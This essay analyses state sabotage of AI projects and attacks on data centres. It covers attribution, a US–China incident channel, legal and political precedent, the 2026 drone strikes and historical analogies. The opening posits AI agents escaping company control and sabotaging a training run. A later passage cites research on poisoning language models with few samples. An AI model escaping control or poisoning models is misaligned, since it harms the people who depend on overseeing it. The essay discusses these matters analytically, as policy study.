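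Such incidents make it harder to say who attacked a data centre. Investigators now have to consider whether any person or government ordered the attack, as well as which one. Suppose that American analysts think there is a 60% chance that China sabotaged a training run, a 20% chance that Russia did, and a 20% chance that a company's AI agents escaped its control and did it. China is the most likely culprit, but there is a 40% chance that retaliating against it would be a mistake.

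A saboteur could exploit this uncertainty by making an operation look like the work of a stray agent. If investigators later discovered the deception, every real accident would look more suspicious. But the uncertainty could also help two governments that wanted to avoid a fight. A victim that suspected sabotage could publicly accept that an AI system had malfunctioned, much as American officials kept quiet about Soviet pilots. The incidents of 2026 would make that explanation easier to believe.

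In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says agents could enter sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident. He warns that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He thinks an AI hotline would be a step in the right direction.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

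Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to set up such a channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The dialogue's next exchange is due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

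Neither statement defines an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. But as of November 17, public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

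The leaders did meet for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that both men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

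Public reports up to late November don't describe a separate session of the new dialogue or show that the incident channel is working. The planned exchange may have taken place within the leaders' meeting or in private. The two countries have kept talking about AI, but they haven't shown that an American official could reach the right person in Beijing during an emergency. Chinese officials may also decline to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

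Covert sabotage is hard to handle even through a working channel between Washington and Beijing. If American AI agents get loose in a Chinese network, Washington can warn Beijing, identify the system and help stop it, and both governments gain from telling the truth. But if Beijing asks about a Chinese training run that the United States secretly sabotaged, Washington must admit the operation, lie or refuse to answer.

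A denial means little if a guilty government would also issue one. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance of American sabotage. If Washington would deny it whether guilty or innocent, a denial should leave Beijing's estimate at 40%. If a guilty Washington would refuse to answer half the time, while an innocent one would always issue a denial, a denial should lower the estimate to 25%. But a refusal to answer would then reveal guilt. To keep its operations secret, Washington would sometimes have to refuse to answer when innocent, and the channel would dispel fewer false suspicions.

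Sharing evidence could help where a promise doesn't. After a suspected accident, a company could give both governments records of what its agents did, and technical staff could compare them with records from the damaged system. Companies would need to keep those records and agree in advance which secrets they could remove. The records couldn't prove that no spy was involved, and a government might forge them. Still, Chinese officials could check them before deciding whether to retaliate.

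## What precedent an operation sets

An operation can set a precedent that influences later decisions, even if the victim never strikes back. A legal precedent changes what states think the law allows. A political precedent gives other governments an example to copy or an excuse to cite. An internal precedent makes it easier for the same government to approve its next operation. Secrecy can prevent a legal precedent and may delay a political one, but it tends to strengthen an internal one.

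### Legal precedent

The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's conduct can't contribute to customary international law unless other states know about it. An operation that nobody discovers therefore doesn't change the law.

If an operation comes to light and its sponsor denies it, other states learn what happened but not whether the sponsor thought it was lawful. The denial may support the existing rule. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming one of the rule's exceptions. A denial supports the rule less strongly, because a government might also hide a lawful operation to avoid retaliation.

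Stuxnet has added very little to the law. The Commission treats silence as acceptance only if states knew enough to react and had reason to. Iran admitted in late 2010 that software had caused problems in some of its centrifuges, and by 2012 The New York Times had reported the American role. Yet neither Iran nor any other state has called the attack a use of force. Iran may not have wanted to reveal the damage or prompt demands for retaliation. Other governments may have welcomed the sabotage, or wanted to keep the same option for themselves. None of these motives implies a belief that the attack was lawful.

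The other peacetime cases that Corn and Jensen discuss for the Lieber Institute, such as possible American interference with North Korean missiles, add little precedent, because the sponsoring states have rarely defended sabotage as a right. To establish a legal right to sabotage dangerous AI projects, a government would have to admit to an operation and justify it openly, and other states would have to accept the justification.

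### Political precedent

Other governments can copy an operation whether or not it was lawful. The victim often learns the most, because its engineers can study the damage and sometimes the tools. Cheap methods are also easier to imitate. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research finding that the number of bad samples needed to corrupt a language model hardly rises with the amount of training data. If that holds for frontier models, North Korea may be able to afford the same methods as the United States.

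Governments also cite each other's acts, and the first to act can't control how others use its example. When the United States recognised Kosovo's independence in 2008, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said it was a special case that set no precedent. Six years later President Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo to justify annexing Crimea. An American president who sabotaged a Chinese AI project might likewise call superintelligence a unique danger. Beijing could then use the same argument to justify sabotaging an American project, and a smaller state could use it to justify sabotaging a neighbour's biology laboratory.

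Secrecy protects against an operation being cited as a precedent only while the operation stays secret. A government doesn't need proof to cite a precedent, so a widely believed accusation may be enough.

### Internal precedent

In 2011 the US Justice Department advised that President Obama could bomb Libya without asking Congress, because the operation served important national interests and would be limited in nature, scope and duration. In 2018 the department relied on that opinion, among others, to defend President Trump's strikes on three Syrian chemical weapons sites, even though the UN Security Council had authorised force in Libya but not in Syria.

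Covert sabotage could become routine in the same way. The first request to sabotage an AI project would raise hard questions about evidence, law and escalation. Once lawyers had answered them in a classified opinion, officials making a second request could cite that opinion and argue only that their case was similar. By then the government would also have staff trained for the work, tools it had already tested and perhaps access to other companies' networks. The broad delegation of cyber approvals since 2018 would make it easier to treat a second operation as ordinary work.

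An operation that stayed secret would set its strongest precedent inside the government that approved it, because no foreign government or outside lawyer could challenge the reasoning. A president could limit the effect by letting the legal opinion expire with the approval. Officials who wanted to repeat the operation would then have to explain how the new case differed from the first and what the first operation had achieved.

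### From Osirak to the bombing of Iran

Israel's attacks on nuclear sites show how a declared precedent can develop over decades. On June 19, 1981, twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It called on Israel to refrain from such attacks and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution and held up a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel, then released them within months.

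Prime Minister Begin said on American television that the raid would be a precedent for every future Israeli government. He said Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Commentators came to call this policy the Begin Doctrine.

Official American opinion of the raid also improved. After the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave a satellite photograph of the wrecked reactor, with a note of thanks, to the general who had commanded the Israeli air force in 1981. A later Israeli leader could reasonably conclude that condemnation would fade if the target was unpopular enough.

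In 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor in Syria. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria also had a weapons programme. Olmert ordered the attack himself. Israel did not acknowledge it until 2018, and made it a public precedent when the chief of the armed forces presented the 1981 and 2007 strikes as a single message to future enemies.

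| Attack | What it took from earlier acts | Response of other governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Osirak, 1981 | No earlier Israeli strike on a reactor to follow | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council |
| Syria, 2007 | Begin's aim of stopping a reactor before it started up, but without his publicity | Little protest, and no condemnation by the Council |
| Iran, 2025 | Begin's doctrine, and spy networks built up during years of covert sabotage | Divided, with support from the G7 group of rich democracies for Israel's right to defend itself |

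Israel also came to apply the doctrine on a larger scale. It bombed a single unfinished reactor in 1981, but in June 2025 it fought a twelve-day war in which it attacked nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists across Iran, reportedly using drones that its agents had hidden inside the country. The United States, which had condemned the 1981 raid, joined the bombing in 2025.

Osirak clearly gave later leaders a policy they could invoke and some experience of how other governments would respond. This history doesn't show that a new legal right has emerged. In 2025 both Israel and the United States told the Security Council that they were acting in self-defence, so they still felt a need to fit their attacks within the Charter. It also doesn't prove that Osirak caused the later attacks, because each Israeli government feared a hostile neighbour with a nuclear weapon and might have bombed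 the site anyway. The milder reaction in 2025 may also have had more to do with Iran's isolation and America's veto than with precedent.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, Iran responded to the American military operation Epic Fury with drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Help Net Security attributes the damage there to debris from a downed drone. Both accounts could be true if air defences hit the drone close to its target.

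The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. In September Amazon concluded that it couldn't restore data held only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

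About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI campus, but didn't attack it. The project is now reportedly under review. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would become targets if fighting resumed. The threats may therefore have influenced where companies build AI infrastructure without Iran carrying them out.

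### Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centres

Russia damaged an important Kyiv data centre on July 2 and began attacking such sites systematically in September. After drones struck Kyiv on September 23, about 100,000 households had internet problems. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* reports that Russia's Defence Ministry claimed strikes on two data centres that day and said the centres carried traffic for Ukraine's Defence Ministry and security agencies. Nobody has independently confirmed this. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the sites "critical civilian infrastructure" that people need for missile and drone warnings.

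The damage varied with how well companies had prepared. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, reports that the provider Utels restored most customers' service in about two hours, while another provider temporarily lost nearly half its network. A strike on September 24 destroyed the Kyiv data centre used by the hosting company MiroHost, though more than 90% of its customers relied on equipment abroad. The next day, Datagroup was attacked but kept its services running from backup sites. Cosmonova's data centre suffered two attacks and shut down, which interrupted several television channels.

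Russia repeated its military explanation on September 26, but the next day its Defence Ministry posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Joking about cutting people off from the internet makes the claim of purely military targeting harder to believe. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Russia was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks.

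Ukraine's government decided on September 25 to strengthen protection of data centres, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. The government was already moving some digital infrastructure underground.

### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex and Sberbank

On October 8 drones hit the Russian technology company Yandex's data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) calls it the first confirmed drone attack of this size on a Russian data centre. Drones struck Yandex's Kaluga site on October 9 and its Vladimir site on October 11. The attacks shut down Sasovo and Vladimir completely and disabled several sections of Kaluga, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

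President Volodymyr Zelensky didn't explicitly claim responsibility, but he said of Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The data centre at Sasovo may not have been the intended target, despite what his remark suggests. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that it stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry and is under British sanctions.

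On October 14 drones hit Sberbank's largest data centre, which is still under construction in Balakovo, near a nuclear power plant. The bank said its services were running normally, though some users reported problems, including with GigaChat, its AI assistant. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that the attack on the city killed one person and damaged homes. Ukrainian officials made no comment, but Fire Point, a Ukrainian arms maker, taunted Russians for thinking the attacks would stop with Yandex, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*. Four days later a drone struck a data centre owned by VK, a social media company, which said its services stayed available.

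The Yandex attacks disrupted payments, taxis, online shops and other companies' websites. *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Yandex restored its main services only by the end of October. By November 30 it had recovered access to 99.99% of the data in its file-storage service. It also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. But its business customers permanently lost 2.84% of the affected data, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, although those who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

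Rebuilding the sites will take longer. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) gives an estimate of up to six months if there are no further attacks. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) expected it to take months or years.

The attacks seem to have done little lasting harm to Russian AI. Early reports suggested that Yandex's three supercomputers might have been damaged. They train the company's language models on Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard to replace. Yandex later said that all three were undamaged and that it was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The company has an obvious reason to play down its losses, and the supercomputers can't train models during the move. But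 Ukraine would have had to hit the machines themselves to cause a long delay.

Russia's government responded by preparing for more attacks. A decree signed by Putin on November 2 requires commercial data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for essential services. Some Russian companies have begun looking for space in Kazakhstan. If they move there, a later attack on their data would have to take place in a country outside the war.

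### What open attacks in wartime establish

The attacks of 2026 show that armed forces now treat data centres as targets, and that fairly cheap drones can shut down large ones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the Kaluga data centre's power capacity at 63 megawatts, about a fifteenth of the lower estimate for Colossus 2. Larger AI sites may have better defences.

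The attacks also show how quickly imitation can spread. Ukraine first hit a Russian data centre 15 days after Russia claimed its two strikes in Kyiv. Within another ten days, drones had hit four more Russian sites, belonging to three companies. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, calls this a new phase of Ukraine's air campaign, which had already begun targeting the infrastructure of big Russian businesses. Ukraine might therefore have attacked data centres even without Russia's example, but Zelensky's explanation suggests that the example mattered.

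None of this establishes a right to sabotage an AI project in peacetime. In war, an army may lawfully attack an object that contributes effectively to military action if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. By claiming that their targets served an enemy's armed forces, Iran and Russia accepted, at least in words, that a data centre isn't a lawful target merely because it is useful to a country. Zelensky's appeal to retaliation has a weaker legal basis. Russia and Ukraine both belong to a treaty that bans reprisals against civilian property, so Ukraine would need to show that the Russian sites had a military use.

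None of the three governments said it wanted to stop a company from completing a dangerous model. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* says the attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, but this is an inference from what was in the buildings. An official who wanted to sabotage a training run for fear of superintelligence could cite the 2026 attacks as precedent only for the type of building targeted.

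The same distinction applied to Iraq's Osirak reactor, where an attack by one side in a war did not make the reactor a legitimate target for other states. Iran bombed it in September 1980, days into its war with Iraq, and did little damage. The Security Council passed no resolution against the raid. When Israel bombed the reactor eight months later, it argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, but the Council condemned the attack.

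Still, governments don't always respect such distinctions. A foreign ministry that wanted to excuse covert sabotage could point out that three countries had recently attacked data centres and suffered few penalties. The attacks of 2026 have probably made sabotage easier to excuse politically, though they provide almost no legal support for it.

### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for the use of computers by states. One is that a state shouldn't conduct or knowingly support computer operations that violate its obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. On December 23, 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut power to about 230,000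 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The norm doesn't apply directly to the attacks of 2026, because drone strikes aren't computer operations. It would apply to covert cyber sabotage that cut a hospital's power along with a data centre's. A spoiled training run is a harder case, because the public might lose no service if the company used the site only for research. Because the norm refers back to existing law, a government that thought its sabotage lawful could also claim to be respecting the norm.

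Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so China could bring its AI data centres within the norm by designating them critical. The United States would be in a poor position to object. In June 2021 President Joe Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack by any means. The official American list of 16 critical sectors includes information technology.

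No court enforces a voluntary norm, and governments that invoke one rely on their reputation for following it. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese data centre and was found out, it would have more trouble winning support against Volt Typhoon, whose access to American networks threatens the services the norm is meant to protect.

### Whether restraint leads to restraint

Critics of sabotage often hope that if their own government holds back, its rivals will too. Supporters reply that a determined rival will attack anyway. The war in Ukraine provides some support for both views. Ukraine had made no confirmed large drone attack on a Russian data centre before Russia's campaign, but that restraint didn't stop Russia from starting. Ukraine abandoned its restraint soon after the campaign intensified.

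Older cases are similarly mixed. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who later defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so American restraint did not reassure them. Other countries might likewise disbelieve a promise not to sabotage AI projects, such as the one Mazarr proposes.

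The United States got better results, for a while, when it combined a promise with pressure. In September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack the other country's trade secrets to help its own companies. The American security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American criminal charges and a reorganisation of China's armed forces may have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

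The weight of a precedent depends on how much the operation would change the rival's behaviour. Suppose China has a 30% chance of sabotaging an American AI project in the next five years if the United States holds back, and a 40% chance if it discovers American sabotage. If China has a 50% chance of discovering an American operation, approving it raises the chance of Chinese sabotage by five percentage points. Anyone who dismisses this increase because rivals will act anyway has to show that discovering the operation wouldn't raise the 30%, not just that the 30% is above zero.

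Exposure could also encourage other countries to attempt sabotage. If it made each of five other governments two percentage points more likely to do so in any given year, the world could expect one extra attempt every ten years. These risks might be acceptable if the operation would prevent a catastrophe, but they would be hard to justify for a delay of two months.

The belief that rivals will attack anyway also supports defence more than sabotage. If China is certain to attack American training runs, American companies need backups, spare equipment and better security whether or not Washington sabotages Chinese runs. Sabotaging a Chinese project protects an American one only if it removes China's ability or desire to attack, and ruining a training run removes neither.

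### Testing a historical analogy

Officials who argue over precedent will turn to history, and they can easily pick the case that suits them. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, advised separating what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed before deciding what to do. They also advised writing down how the present resembles the past case and how it differs before drawing a lesson.

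Neustadt and May's examples include the American swine flu scare of 1976. A new strain killed one soldier, and officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped when some developed a rare paralysis. If officials had listed the differences from 1918, they would have included that the new strain wasn't spreading beyond one army base.

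Officials who suspect a Chinese superintelligence project might know that a company is running a very large cluster of chips, but not whether AI systems or people direct the research. They might presume that Beijing would use the result to dominate other countries and that sabotage would stay secret. An analogy with Osirak could easily lead them to treat these presumptions as facts, because Begin's government was openly dealing with a hostile state's nuclear reactor.

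The table applies the next step to the nuclear cases that officials would be most likely to cite.

| Case | Likenesses to a frontier AI project | Differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's bomb, 1961–64 | A great power's project, and doubtful intelligence about its progress | The United States already had the weapon and could deter China from using it |
| Osirak, 1981 | Expensive equipment, and fear of what it might later produce | France had supplied the reactor and inspectors could visit it, while an AI company can copy its model and move it |
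| Stuxnet, from 2008 | Secret damage by computer to machines that often fail anyway | Iran had few ways to reply in kind, while China could sabotage the same sort of equipment in the United States |

The similarities support the modest lessons that intelligence about a rival's secret project may be badly wrong and that a leader who attacks once may leave successors a doctrine. But the differences mean these cases can't show that an attacker can expect to escape serious retaliation, which is the lesson supporters of sabotage most want. Iraq and Syria were much weaker than Israel, Iran was much weaker than the United States, and in 1964 American leaders decided against attacking China. The nuclear record contains no case in which one great power sabotaged another's most valued project and then faced the response. Opponents of sabotage can't rely much on the Chinese case either, since deterrence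 might not work against a superintelligence.

Neustadt and May add a question that Russell Alexander, a public health expert, asked his colleagues during the swine flu debate: what new facts would change their minds, and by when would they need them? An official who cites Osirak in favour of sabotage should have to answer it in writing before the president decides. The official might answer that the analogy would fail if the company kept copies of its model in another city, in which case somebody should find out whether such copies exist.
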